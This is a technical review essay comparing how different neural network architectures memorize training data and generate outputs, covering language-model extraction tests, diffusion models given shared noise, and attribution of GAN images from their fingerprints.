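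Extraction tests whether a language model can reproduce a training passage. In a common version, researchers give the model the first 50 tokens of the passage and have it generate the next 50, choosing the most probable token each time. They count the passage as memorized only if all 50 generated tokens match the original.

This test detects the repeated text that the counterfactual measure discounts. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) reports that the passages models of every size could recite were mostly unconventional text, such as code, or heavily duplicated text, such as software licenses. Two architectures' ability to recite the same common license is weak evidence that they treat rare examples alike.

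The test is also strict, so small differences between models can greatly change which passages count as memorized. If a model's top choice is right for 99% of tokens and its errors are independent, it completes all 50 tokens correctly about 61% of the time. At 95%, it does so about 8% of the time.

### Image classifiers

Feldman and Zhang compared four convolutional architectures on CIFAR-100: ResNet-50, ResNet-18, Inception and DenseNet. They computed each architecture's memorization scores from 2,000 training runs. They used a second set of ResNet-50 runs as the seed baseline.

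They then took the images that scored above a threshold for each architecture and divided the number of images in both sets by the number in either. They did this at many thresholds and found high overlap between ResNet-50 and the other architectures. The two sets of ResNet-50 runs agreed closely until the threshold approached 1, where so few images remain that small differences in score can change the result. Architectures whose scores differed more from ResNet-50's also tended to differ more from it in accuracy.

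Chance could not produce high overlap. With ResNet-50, 18,099 of the 50,000 training images scored above 0.25. Two unrelated sets of this size would have an overlap of only 0.22. Higher thresholds give smaller sets, which would overlap even less by chance.

Much of the agreement between architectures follows from how memorization is measured. Standard networks classify 95% to 100% of their training images correctly, so an image's score is close to 1 minus the probability that a network classifies it correctly without having trained on it. That probability depends on how difficult the image is, and images that are difficult for one architecture tend to be difficult for others. The rest of the training set provides little help in predicting the label of an atypical or mislabeled image, so any network that fits the image has to memorize it.

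Memorizing atypical images also makes networks more accurate. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of images in which memorizing a training image raised accuracy on a particular test image by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,095 pairs in one set of ResNet-50 runs and 1,062 in another, and about 82% of the pairs from each set of runs also appeared in the other. The pairs were also similar across architectures. Removing the training images in these pairs lowered ResNet-50's test accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Nearly all of the loss came from the paired test images, where accuracy fell from 72% to 45%. Anyone who chooses a network for its accuracy will therefore tend to choose one that memorizes these training images.

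The final layer, which has much the same form in all four architectures, does not seem to explain the agreement. When Feldman and Zhang kept a trained ResNet-50's features fixed and retrained only that layer on random subsets, just 38 images scored above 0.25. Most memorization must happen in the earlier layers, where the architectures differ.

As with the learning-order scores described earlier, averaging over many networks makes the agreement look closer than it would be between two individual networks. The comparison also included no transformers.

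### A random number hidden in the training text

Shared difficulty matters less for random examples, because no network can infer them from the rest of the data. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) planted a "canary", a sentence such as "The random number is 281265017", in a small collection of financial news. They trained language models on the text and measured how much each model revealed about the number.

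Their measure, exposure, compares the planted number with all the numbers they could have planted. If there are N possibilities, and the planted one is in position r when a model ranks them from most to least probable, then

exposure = log₂ N − log₂ r.

With nine random digits, N is one billion. Exposure is about 30 if the planted number ranks first and about 20 if it ranks thousandth. The researchers estimated the rank by fitting a curve to the models' probabilities, so their exposure estimates can exceed 30. The table shows results for models with about 620,000 weights each.

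| Architecture | Versions tested | Test loss | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU (recurrent) | 2 | 1.18 | 36–37 |
| LSTM (recurrent) | 2 | 1.16–1.17 | 35–38 |
| Standard convolutional | 3 | 1.25–1.29 | 19–24 |
| WaveNet (convolutional) | 2 | 1.24–1.25 | 18–20 |

All of the architectures memorized something about the number, but the recurrent networks memorized more than the convolutional ones. In another experiment on the same text, Carlini and colleagues could always extract the number when exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31. By that standard, the recurrent networks had memorized it completely. In the convolutional networks, it ranked between about 60th and 4,000th out of a billion.

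The convolutional networks also had higher test loss, so they may have memorized less because they learned less overall. Batch size had an effect too, as LSTMs trained with larger batches memorized significantly more than those trained with smaller ones, despite nearly equal losses. The experiment measured how strongly each architecture memorized a single sentence, so it cannot show whether different architectures would memorize the same sentences out of many.

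### Three language model families with no overlap

In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) compared which passages different models memorize. They fine-tuned models from three families, Pythia, OLMo-2 and Qwen-3, on the same million passages of web text, then ran the 50-token extraction test.

Models from the same family memorized many of the same passages. A Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights memorized 96% of the passages that a 1-billion-weight version memorized, and a 12-billion-weight version memorized about 80% of those that the 1.4-billion-weight model did. Copies trained with three different seeds also all memorized a common set of passages.

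Borkar and colleagues found no overlap between the passages that different model families memorized, whether they compared the smaller models or the larger ones. Each model was also poor at predicting the passages that other families had memorized. The researchers conclude that each architecture's inductive biases, including its tokenizer and attention, lead it to memorize different passages.

They argue that the same passages are nevertheless simple for all three families. As evidence, they measured how many bits per token a standard compression program needed to store the passages that Pythia had memorized. The results for the three families had correlations of 0.95 to 0.99. But the compression program was the same each time and used only the models' tokenizers, not the models themselves. The high correlations were therefore nearly guaranteed and are little evidence of which passages are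 easy for the networks.

The lack of overlap is also surprising because models that memorize passages independently should still share some by chance. The larger Pythia, OLMo-2 and Qwen-3 models memorized 0.33%, 8.90% and 3.45% of the passages, and the smaller ones 0.17%, 0.40% and 0.86%. The number of passages two models should both memorize by chance is the product of their shares times one million.

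| Families compared | Expected by chance, smaller models | Expected by chance, larger models | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia and OLMo-2 | 7 | 290 | 0 |
| Pythia and Qwen-3 | 15 | 110 | 0 |
| OLMo-2 and Qwen-3 | 34 | 3,100 | 0 |

The true chance level should be higher, because all three families mostly memorize compressible text. If every memorized passage came from the most compressible fifth of the dataset, the expected numbers would be five times as large. Different inductive biases could reduce the overlap to the chance level. It would fall to zero only if each family avoided the passages that the others memorize, and nothing in the training would obviously cause that.

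A more likely explanation is that the researchers compared passages that did not line up. The three families have different tokenizers, so 50 tokens cover a different amount of text in each, and the continuation a model has to recite starts and ends in different places. Borkar and colleagues do not explain how they matched passages across tokenizers. If they compared the continuations as exact strings or lists of token numbers, two models that could recite the same article would almost never count as matching. If they had compared passages by their position in the dataset, some should have matched by chance alone. The models predict one another's memorized passages poorly, which supports the original conclusion unless the same mismatch affected that result.

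Even if the result is right, it does not isolate the effect of architecture, because all three families are transformers and they differ in pretraining data, tokenizer and size.

The same study offers clearer evidence about the training objective. Its main experiment used distillation, in which a small model learns to match a larger model's probabilities for every possible next token. A distilled Pythia model memorized 0.07% of the passages, while the same model fine-tuned in the ordinary way memorized 0.17%. There were 494 passages that the ordinarily fine-tuned model memorized with all three seeds and the distilled model did not memorize with any. The architecture and the passages were the same in both cases, so changing the objective changed which passages the model memorized.

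### What makes a passage easy to memorize

Memorization can follow similar patterns in different models even when the models memorize different passages. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) trained a classifier to predict which passages a model would memorize during fine-tuning. They used Pythia, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.2 models and six types of text, including emails, books and code. The classifier used measurements from before fine-tuning, such as how well the model already predicted a passage and how much one training step on the passage improved the prediction.

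On the model family it was trained on, the classifier ranked a random memorized passage above a random non-memorized one 96.4% of the time on average. When the researchers applied it to another family, the figure was 92.4%. But the classifier used measurements from the model whose memorization it was predicting, so it could be accurate on both families even if they memorize different passages. When it used only the compressibility of the text, the figure fell to between 69% and 72%. How well a particular model fits a passage therefore predicts memorization much better than how simple the text is.

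That fit depends partly on pretraining data. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith counted how often each passage's 8-grams occurred in the Pile, Pythia's pretraining corpus. For web text, the median count was about 40,800 among passages that Pythia could already predict almost perfectly, and no more than 6 among the rest. Two models with the same architecture but different pretraining corpora would therefore start out predicting different passages well, and could then memorize different ones.

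Repetition in the fine-tuning data, by contrast, should lead different families to memorize some of the same passages, because it is a property of the dataset. Among passages that were about equally easy for a model to learn, the memorized ones usually shared more 8-grams with the rest of the fine-tuning data, and this was true of all three families. This is another reason to doubt an overlap of zero.

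Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that three commercial models from different companies had memorized the same copyrighted books to similar extents, with correlations of at least 0.90. The companies do not fully disclose their training data. Popular books are widely copied and quoted, so even very different models would probably memorize the same ones.

### Transformers and recurrent models trained on the same corpus

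A direct test of architecture would compare models pretrained on the same text. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) covers 20 models from six families with known pretraining data. But their pretraining data ranges from billions to trillions of tokens, so differences between the families could come from the data rather than the architecture.

*Revenge of the Fallen?* (2024) used Pythia, Mamba and RWKV models, all trained on the Pile, to predict measurements of how people process language. There seems to be no published study of whether these models memorize the same passages, but they would be suitable for one. Pythia and Mamba also have the same tokenizer, so researchers could match passages exactly. The Pythia models trained with ten different seeds, described earlier, could provide a baseline for models with the same architecture.

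Mamba's difficulty with copying long strings might not prevent it from reproducing its training data. The text of a memorized passage comes from the weights, so the state only needs to track which passage the model is reproducing and how far along it is. Identifying one position in a corpus of 300 billion tokens takes about 38 bits, which two 32-bit numbers can hold. If Mamba and Pythia memorize different passages, the more likely cause is that some passages are easier for one model to learn than for the other.

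## Diffusion models that turn the same noise into the same image

To test Betker's claim that convolutional and transformer generators produce the same images, researchers can give two diffusion models the same noise and compare the resulting images pair by pair. They can't test it by counting errors, because a generated image has no right answer. Comparing random samples doesn't work either, because even a single model produces a different image each time.

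### How noise determines the image

The network in a diffusion model is a denoiser, which receives an image with added noise and estimates the clean image. Many clean images could have produced the same noisy one, and the estimate with the lowest expected squared error is their average, weighted by their probability. At high noise levels this average is a blur, and at low levels it is close to one particular image.

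To generate an image, a program called a sampler starts with pure noise. It runs the denoiser, moves every pixel a small step toward the estimate, and repeats this at a slightly lower noise level until no noise remains. Some samplers add a little fresh noise after each step, but a deterministic sampler adds none, so the final image depends only on the denoiser and the starting noise. If two models use the same deterministic sampler and starting noise, any difference between their images must come from their denoisers.

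### Agreement among seven models

*The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2023 and since revised) compared seven diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10. Six were U-Nets and one, U-ViT, was a transformer. The models also differed in their training losses, noise schedules and samplers, and two generated images in a single step.

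The researchers gave every model the same 10,000 noise patterns. They compared the resulting images using a network built to detect copied pictures, which converts each image into a list of numbers. The similarity of two images is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. The reproducibility score of two models is the share of noise patterns for which the two models' images have a similarity above 0.6.

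Even the two least similar models had a score of 0.7, so for every pair of models, at least 70% of the noise patterns led to closely matching images. A simpler score, the fraction of image pairs whose pixels differ by less than 15 on average on a scale from 0 to 255, had a lowest value of 0.68.

This is some of the best evidence for Betker's claim, since the models were trained separately, most of them by different research groups. In a wider comparison by the same researchers, architecture still had some influence. Models with similar architectures had higher scores, as did models that differed only in their sampler. The U-Nets contain some attention layers, so the contrast is milder than one between pure convolution and pure attention.

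A seed baseline would show how much of the remaining disagreement comes from architecture. In the nearest equivalent, Zhang and colleagues trained a new network on 50,000 images generated by an existing network with the same architecture. The two networks had a reproducibility score of 0.80. Their training images differed, so this is not a true seed baseline, but it suggests that two networks with the same architecture can also score well below 1.

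Models that take a class label, such as "plane", as an extra input also produced similar images when given the same label and noise. For models trained on ImageNet, the researchers lowered the similarity threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 because the images are more complex, so those scores are not comparable with the CIFAR-10 scores.

Agreement between U-Nets and transformers fell noticeably when the models had to fill in a missing part of an image. U-Nets still agreed with each other, as did transformers. In this task, the sampler repeatedly adjusts the image to match the visible part, so the denoiser may receive noisy images unlike those in its training. The adjustment also depends on how small changes in the denoiser's input affect its output, which can differ between networks with similar outputs. Zhang and colleagues suggested both explanations but did not test them. The result fits the pattern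 in image classifiers, where architectures agree more on familiar inputs than on unfamiliar ones.

### Copying a few images, generalizing from many

The reason for agreement depends on the number of training images. For a finite training set y₁, …, y_N, the denoiser with the lowest possible training loss is

D(x) = Σ wᵢyᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖x − yᵢ‖² / 2σ²),

where x is the noisy image and σ is the noise level. The weights add up to 1, so the estimate is an average of the training images in which the closest ones count most.

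Suppose two single-pixel training images have brightness 0 and 10, and the noisy pixel has brightness 6. At σ = 10, the two images get similar weights and the estimate is about 5.25. At σ = 1, the brighter image gets nearly all the weight and the estimate is almost exactly 10. As the noise level falls, the sampler therefore moves toward one training image and ends up copying it.

Zhang and colleagues found that when the training set was small relative to the network, trained networks came close to this formula. They produced the same images because they copied the same training examples. With more training images, the networks could no longer memorize them all, and agreement between models fell. Agreement rose again once the training set was large enough for the models to generate images that were not in it.

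The training loss alone does not explain why the models agree on new images. Zhang and colleagues believe that the models learn the distribution the training images came from. To support this, they used artificial data for which the best denoiser is known, and the trained network came closer to that denoiser as the number of examples grew. The same check is impossible for photographs because nobody knows their true distribution.

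### Why other generators lack this agreement

Zhang and colleagues found no comparable agreement between two generative adversarial networks (GANs) trained on CIFAR-10, or between two variational autoencoders (VAEs) trained on handwritten digits. A GAN learns to turn random numbers into images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. A VAE learns to compress images into a few numbers and reconstruct them, and it generates new images from random numbers.

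They attribute the lack of agreement to a failure to capture the distribution of the data. But *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2026) explains that two GANs could capture it perfectly and still disagree. Suppose a face generator turns two random numbers into a face. One model might use the first number for hair color and the second for pose, while another does the reverse, because training favors neither arrangement. Over many samples, both models produce the same range of faces, but they turn the same two numbers into different faces.

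A diffusion model starts from noise with the same dimensions as the image and is trained to estimate the clean image from a noisy one. The data distribution determines the best estimate for every noisy image. Two models that have the best denoiser for the same distribution therefore turn the same noise into the same image if they use the same deterministic sampler, whatever their architectures.

### Models trained on different images

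If models learn the underlying distribution, they should agree even when they share no training images. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* by training pairs of U-Nets on non-overlapping subsets of CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs. The subsets ranged in size from one image to 100,000.

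With up to 100 training images, each network reproduced images from its own training set, so the two outputs differed. With 1,000 images, the outputs resembled training images but were distorted in places. With 100,000 images, the two networks generated nearly identical faces that did not resemble any image in their training sets.

This experiment varied the training data but kept the architecture the same within each pair of networks. Kadkhodaie and colleagues attribute the agreement to inductive bias. They found that the networks break a noisy image down into wave-like patterns that follow its contours, then weaken the patterns that are more likely to be noise. The networks partly kept to these patterns even when the researchers trained them on artificial images for which other patterns would have worked better. Two U-Nets may therefore agree both because they share this bias and because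 their training images are similar.

The sampler in this experiment added fresh noise at every step, and both networks received the same sequence of added noise. *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization* (Emmerling, Günther and Kappel, 2026) used the original networks to test which noise mattered. The images had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 when the added noise was the same and 0.02 when it differed. When the added noise stayed the same, changing the starting noise lowered the similarity only from 0.93 to 0.89.

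With this type of sampler, "the same noise" therefore has to include the noise added during sampling. Replacing that noise in the first or last fifth of the process changed the final image less than replacing it in the middle. Even with the same noise, networks trained on very few faces produced different faces. But Emmerling and colleagues found close matches between two networks trained on only 500 butterfly photographs each, perhaps because such photographs are much alike. The number of images needed for agreement probably depends on how varied they are.

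### Disagreement at low noise levels

Two models can generate similar faces from pure noise and still differ in how they remove small amounts of noise. In *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, Pavlova and Wei (2025) trained two U-Nets on separate sets of 100,000 CelebA images. They added different amounts of noise to clean photographs and compared the directions in which the two networks would move the pixels. The directions had a high cosine similarity at the highest noise level, σ = 1, but a similarity of only 0.55 at σ = 0.001.

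Each denoising step also made the two networks' images more alike when there was a lot of noise, but less alike when there was very little. The final images still looked alike in the second case, because the changes at such low noise levels are tiny. The networks were also bad at removing so little noise, and below σ = 0.05, denoising moved images further from the clean originals.

This disagreement matters little for generating pictures, but more for a proposed defense that uses a diffusion model to remove the alterations from adversarial examples. Two diffusion models that generate nearly identical images might not remove the same alterations.

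Two models can also agree without having learned the data correctly. *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (Maillard and Goldt, 2026) analyzes simple linear generators whose data vary most along one direction. With enough data, the outputs of two such generators can match almost perfectly even though neither has found that direction, because it is one of very many and has almost no effect on the overall similarity. Models can also match closely while missing the same kinds of image entirely.

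### How much the mean and covariance predict

Wang and colleagues trained a U-Net and a diffusion transformer on each half of a set of 60,000 small face photographs. Given the same noise, all four networks produced similar faces. The faces were closer to one another than to the nearest training images, so the networks were not copying.

The researchers trace much of this similarity to two simple statistics, the mean and the covariance of the training images. The mean μ is the average image. The covariance Σ is a table of how much each pixel varies and how strongly each pair of pixels varies together. Random halves of a large dataset have almost the same mean and covariance.

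If the data followed a normal distribution with these statistics, the best denoiser would be linear, meaning that each output pixel would be a weighted sum of the input pixels plus a constant. A formula then gives the final image directly:

x₀ = μ + Σ^½ (Σ + σ²I)^−½ (x_T − μ).

Here x_T is the starting noise, σ is its level, and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

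The formula is easiest to follow for a single pixel with variance v. As the noise level s falls from σ to 0, the deterministic sampler changes the pixel value x at the rate

dx/ds = s(x − μ) / (v + s²).

The solution keeps x − μ proportional to √(v + s²), so the pixel's distance from the mean ends at √v / √(v + σ²) times its starting value.

If μ = 0, v = 4, σ = 80 and the starting noise value is 80, the final value is 80 × 2 / √6,404, or about 2. The starting value is about one standard deviation above the mean of the noise, and the final value is about one standard deviation above the mean of the data. If the other half of the dataset had a variance of 4.1 instead of 4, the result would be about 2.02, so a small difference between the halves barely changes the output. For whole images, the same calculation applies to each principal component, a pattern of pixels that vary together.

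Faces generated with this formula looked similar to those from the U-Nets and transformers, although at 64 × 64 pixels they were visibly worse around edges. The formula doesn't depend on the network, which would explain why different architectures agree. The theory also fits the disagreement at low noise, because in it fine details depend on principal components with little variance, and models need more training images to agree on these than on broad shapes.

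The formula explains only part of the networks' behavior. Images closer to its prediction were more consistent between the two halves of the data, but the correlation was 0.244, which accounts for about 6% of the variance. The networks also differed from one another much more than the linear theory predicts. Wang and colleagues attribute the excess to nonlinear effects, which could depend on architecture. For 64-pixel faces, transformers trained on separate data agreed with each other more closely than U-Nets did at every dataset size tested.

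To test the theory, the researchers made training sets with different statistics. They sorted face photographs by their second principal component and took 3,000 from the bottom, middle and top of the ranking. Another set combined photographs from both extremes, which changed the variance. For both U-Nets and transformers, models trained on these sets produced less similar images from the same noise than models trained on random sets did.

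This confirms that agreement depends on the training data having similar statistics. It is weaker evidence that the mean and covariance are the statistics that matter, because the selection also changed the kinds of faces in each set. A stricter test would use datasets with the same mean and covariance but different content.

### Small changes to a U-Net

Other experiments make architecture look much more important. In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) trained variants of a U-Net on the same 1,000 CelebA images and gave them the same noise. They changed three features of the network:

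- Pooling layers shrink the image inside the network. More of them allow each output pixel to depend on a larger part of the input.
- Channels are the parallel sets of values that the network computes at each position. Fewer channels mean less capacity.
- Padding determines what the network receives beyond the edge of an image. Zero padding surrounds the image with zeros, while circular padding continues it from the opposite edge.

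| U-Net variant | Images generated |
|---|---|
| Standard (three pooling layers, zero padding) | New, fairly realistic faces |
| Four pooling layers | Mostly copies of training images |
| Two pooling layers | Highly distorted faces |
| Fewer channels | Blurred faces |
| Circular padding | Images that ignore where facial features belong |

Levine and Weiss judged the images by eye and did not report results for different seeds. Another seed might change the details of a face, but it is unlikely to turn new faces into copies.

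They also prove that some simple architectures limit what a model can generate. A diffusion model with a linear denoiser always produces a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of its training data, whatever else the data contain. To illustrate, they built a dataset with two clusters of points and another with three, chosen to have the same mean and covariance. The linear model generated the same kind of cloud of points after training on either one. Here the similarity comes from a shared architecture rather than shared training data.

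More complex denoisers can use more information about the data. If the denoiser is a polynomial of degree d, the generated distribution depends only on the first 2d moments of the data, which are averages of products of up to 2d pixel values. For example, a denoiser of degree 3 uses moments up to the sixth.

Other theorems concern bottlenecks, which force all information about the image through a small set of numbers. A linear denoiser with a bottleneck of K numbers keeps only the K principal components with the most variance, so its images lose fine detail. Any denoiser with a bottleneck of h numbers generates images that lie on a surface with h dimensions. If the real images do not lie on such a surface, the model cannot match their distribution, however much data it is trained on.

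The same pattern appeared in simple fully connected networks trained on the 1,000 faces. A network with 1,000 units in its hidden layers copied the training images, while networks with 500 and 100 units produced new but less detailed ones. The theorem may not apply as directly to U-Nets, which also pass information from early layers straight to late ones, bypassing their narrowest point.

### Whether dataset size explains the difference

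Part of the conflict between these results probably comes from the number of training images. Levine and Weiss used 1,000, about the number at which the U-Nets of Kadkhodaie and colleagues began to change from copying to generalizing. The networks that Wang and colleagues trained mostly copied their data at 1,000 images or fewer and generalized from 3,000 upward, although this varied with the network's capacity and the image size. Near this transition, a small change in architecture can determine whether a network copies.

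In *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026) derive a rule for where the change occurs. They analyze idealized models in which each pixel depends on only part of the noisy image, such as a small patch around it. The model uses that part to infer which training image the noisy image came from. It copies when the part contains more information than the logarithm of the number of training images, because that is enough to identify a single one.

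Identifying one image takes about 10 bits in a set of 1,000, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and about 17 bits in a set of 100,000. A U-Net with four pooling layers gives each pixel a larger view, which may contain more than 10 bits but fewer than 17. If the rule also holds for trained networks, this U-Net would copy its training data with 1,000 images but might not with 100,000, and its output could then resemble that of the standard version.

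Some differences would remain no matter how much data the networks trained on. A network with circular padding and no other information about position treats every location alike, so shifting the noise just shifts the image. It therefore cannot learn where in the frame a face belongs.

In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) found a similar effect with MNIST, which has 60,000 training images. Circular padding made a ResNet's outputs look more like textures and less like digits. Changing the padding does not change the number of weights, so Betker's condition that models have enough weights and training time would not exclude this case.

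They also trained a ResNet and a U-Net on 32 × 32-pixel CelebA faces. Each output pixel in the ResNet could depend on an area of at most 17 × 17 pixels, while the U-Net could use the whole image. From the same noise, the U-Net produced more clearly structured faces. So agreement between architectures seems to require enough training images and networks that can use the relevant parts of the image. The U-Nets and transformers that Zhang and colleagues compared met both conditions, since researchers had designed them to generate good images.

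Repeating Levine and Weiss's changes with 100,000 images and several seeds could test this explanation. If it is right, the standard network and the one with four pooling layers should generate similar faces, while the versions with two pooling layers or circular padding should still differ from them.

### Whether locality comes from the network or the data

Researchers also disagree about why diffusion models generalize. Kamb and Ganguli attribute generalization to two properties of convolutional networks. Locality means that each pixel's estimate depends only on a nearby patch, and translation equivariance means that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. These properties prevent the network from learning the denoiser that copies whole training images.

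They derived the best denoiser that has both properties. It works like the copying formula, but handles each pixel separately, comparing the patch around that pixel with patches from all the training images. The result is a mosaic of patches from different training images.

For example, suppose the training set contains only one all-black image and one all-white image, and each patch is three pixels wide. A denoiser that uses whole images can produce only those two images. The local version can produce any black-and-white pattern in which each pixel matches the majority color of the patch around it, and there are a huge number of these patterns.

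This theory predicted the individual outputs of small convolutional networks from their starting noise. It accounted for a median of 89% to 96% of the variation in pixel values, depending on the network and dataset. It also reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. In the late stages of generation, each pixel depends on a patch less than about five pixels wide, so the networks cannot keep the number of legs consistent across distant parts of the image.

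For a U-Net with attention layers, the figure fell to 77%, compared with 48% for the formula that copies whole images. This network often produced a more coherent object than the predicted mosaic, so attention seems to add coordination between distant parts of the image, which convolution lacks.

According to Levine and Weiss, *Locality in image diffusion models emerges from data statistics* (Lukoianov and colleagues, 2025) instead attributes the models' ability to generate new images to the statistics of the data. Neighboring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so the best linear denoiser estimates each pixel by giving most of the weight to its neighbors. A network with no built-in preference for nearby pixels could learn to do this from the images alone. Hunt and colleagues report that Lukoianov and colleagues used linear denoisers to work out what size and shape the patches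 should be.

Some of Kamb and Ganguli's own measurements also suggest that the training data shapes the network's behavior. Their U-Net could use the entire image at every step, but it learned to rely on only a few pixels around each point in the late steps. The theory also depends on patch sizes measured in the trained networks, so it does not explain why the networks use those sizes.

Attention can connect any two parts of an image, but Hunt and colleagues found that a local theory also predicted the images of diffusion transformers and of U-Nets with attention. The theory accounted for about 90% of the variation after 10 to 30 epochs, so convolution can't be the only source of locality. The fit slowly declined with further training, which suggests that the networks later learned to use more distant parts of the image.

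Levine and Weiss argue that neither data statistics nor patch size alone is a sufficient explanation. All their U-Nets had the same data, but only some of them copied. The standard version and the one with fewer channels could use equally large patches but produced different images. Most plausibly, the data make nearby pixels the most useful, while the architecture limits which pixels a network can use and how well it can use them.

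### Autoregressive generators

Betker also claims that autoregressive generators produce the same images as diffusion models. The shared-noise experiments do not test this, because an autoregressive model makes a series of random choices and has no starting noise to share. Wang and colleagues give this difference as a reason their explanation applies less directly to autoregressive models, but they did not test any.

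GANs and VAEs show that training on the same data does not make every kind of generator turn the same noise into the same image. Generators that differ in this way could still produce the same range of images overall, and Betker's claim probably can't mean more than that for autoregressive models.

Results from ordinary diffusion models may not carry over to autoregressive models. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends Kamb and Ganguli's theory to diffusion models that start from random tokens and gradually replace them. Locality and equivariance were not enough to explain masked diffusion, which starts with every token hidden and fills them in, so the theory for it needed further assumptions about the architecture and the training process. Masked diffusion is closer to autoregression than ordinary diffusion is, since masked and autoregressive models both build an image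 by choosing missing tokens.

A direct test would require training both kinds of generator on the same images, comparing how often each type of content appears in large collections of their outputs, and testing whether a classifier can tell the two collections apart.

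## Identifying the generator from its output

One way to test whether two generators differ is to train a classifier to identify which one produced an output. Researchers label many outputs from each generator by source, train the classifier on some of them, and test it on the rest. If it does better than guessing, the outputs contain a regularity specific to their source, called a fingerprint.

The test can show that generators differ, but not by how much. Suppose two generators produce the same images, except that one makes every brightness value even. A classifier could tell them apart every time, although no person would notice the difference. Chance-level accuracy also doesn't prove that two generators are the same, because a better classifier might still find a difference.

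### How small differences add up

Suppose model A uses "however" 1.0 times per thousand words and model B uses it 1.1 times. In a 500-word text, the word appears 0.5 times on average for A and 0.55 times for B. The best rule based on this word alone, guessing B if it appears and A if it doesn't, is right only 51.5% of the time.

With 2,000 such texts from the same model, the expected counts are 1,000 for A and 1,100 for B, with a standard deviation of about 32. Choosing the model whose expected count is closer to the observed count is now right about 94% of the time.

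A classifier that sees only one text can combine evidence from many words instead. If 400 words differ in frequency as much as "however" does, each model uses half of them more often than the other does, and the words occur independently, the best classifier could identify which model wrote a single 500-word text about 75% of the time. Yet replacing 2% of A's words would give A the same word frequencies as B. The classifier also has to learn from examples which words matter, so its accuracy depends on how many examples it has.

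### GANs that differ in architecture, data or seed

Yu, Davis and Fritz (2018), in *Attributing Fake Images to GANs*, varied the architecture, training images and random seed of GANs separately. They trained four types of GAN on the same photographs. They trained ten copies of one type, ProGAN, on sets of 100,000 photographs that differed from a base set by anywhere from one photograph to all of them. They also trained ten copies of ProGAN that differed only in seed. They then trained a classifier on 100,000 images per source to identify which GAN produced an image, or whether it was a real photograph.

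| What differed | Accuracy, faces | Accuracy, bedrooms | Distance ratio, faces | Distance ratio, bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 99.4% | 98.6% | 2.36 | 5.27 |
| Training images | 99.5% | 97.7% | 1.08 | 1.64 |
| Seed | 99.1% | 97.0% | 1.10 | 1.29 |

Random guessing would be right 20% of the time in the first row and about 9% in the others. The classifier could not distinguish two ProGANs trained with the same seed and data, which suggests that it was not exploiting a flaw in the setup. A 24 × 24 pixel patch from a face was enough to identify the seed with 99.2% accuracy.

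These results do not isolate the effect of architecture. Yu and colleagues used one trained copy of each type of GAN, so the classifier may have recognized each copy's particular weights. GANs that differed only in their seed could be told apart with 99% accuracy, so differences in architecture could hardly have raised accuracy further. Two of the four types, CramerGAN and MMDGAN, may also have the same architecture. *Deepfake Network Architecture Attribution* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) reports that they use the same generator and differ only in the loss.

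The distance ratios are more informative. Each ratio divides the distance between images from different sources by the distance between two batches from one source, so a ratio of 1 means that the sources are no farther apart than the batches. The distances were measured with a general-purpose image classifier that had not been trained to recognize GANs. On faces, copies with different seeds have ratios close to 1, while different types of GAN are clearly farther apart. Part of this gap exists because comparisons with real photographs make up 40% of the pairs in the first row and 18% in the last.

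### Traces of architecture throughout the image

Yang and colleagues separated the effects of architecture and weights by where they appear in the image. A generator's layers apply the same operations at every position, so any trace of the architecture should be the same everywhere. Traces of particular weights may depend on what the image shows at each position, such as an eye or a mouth.

A classifier learned to distinguish four types of GAN from image patches at a single position in a four-by-four grid. Its accuracy was above 90% at nearly every position, compared with 25% for guessing. When the four sources were ProGANs with different seeds, a classifier trained on one central position was 99% accurate there but only about 50% accurate at many others. Since 50% is still twice the chance level, some traces of the seed also extend across the image.

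This experiment again used one copy of each type of GAN. For a stricter test, the researchers trained a classifier on one set of models and tested it on models it had not seen. They designed the classifier to give patches from the same architecture similar representations wherever they came from. The table compares this classifier with the method of Yu and colleagues. Random guessing among the four architectures and real photographs would be right 20% of the time.

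| Source of the test images | New method, faces | New method, bedrooms | Earlier method, faces | Earlier method, bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same models as in training | 100% | 100% | 98.9% | 99.3% |
| New seeds | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 83.5% | 88.7% |
| New loss | 99.5% | 99.9% | 87.1% | 89.3% |
| Fine-tuned on other images | 97.7% | 97.5% | 35.2% | 35.2% |
| Trained on another dataset | 95.0% | 83.5% | 38.5% | 21.9% |

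In the last row, a classifier trained on images from face-generating GANs identifies the architecture of bedroom-generating GANs, or the reverse. It must therefore be using something that depends on the architecture and persists when the data changes completely. This is much better evidence for a trace of architecture than high accuracy on familiar models. The earlier method's near-chance results show how much it relied on image content or particular weights. The seed test is narrower because only ProGAN had copies with new seeds.

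The result also held for a more varied collection of 59 publicly available GANs with ten architectures. For models that generated unfamiliar content, the new method was 92.9% accurate, compared with 53.2% for the earlier one.

### How upsampling and convolution leave traces

A GAN's generator typically starts with a small grid of numbers and doubles its width and height several times to produce a full image. This enlargement, called upsampling, requires filling in values between the existing ones, which can be done in several ways.

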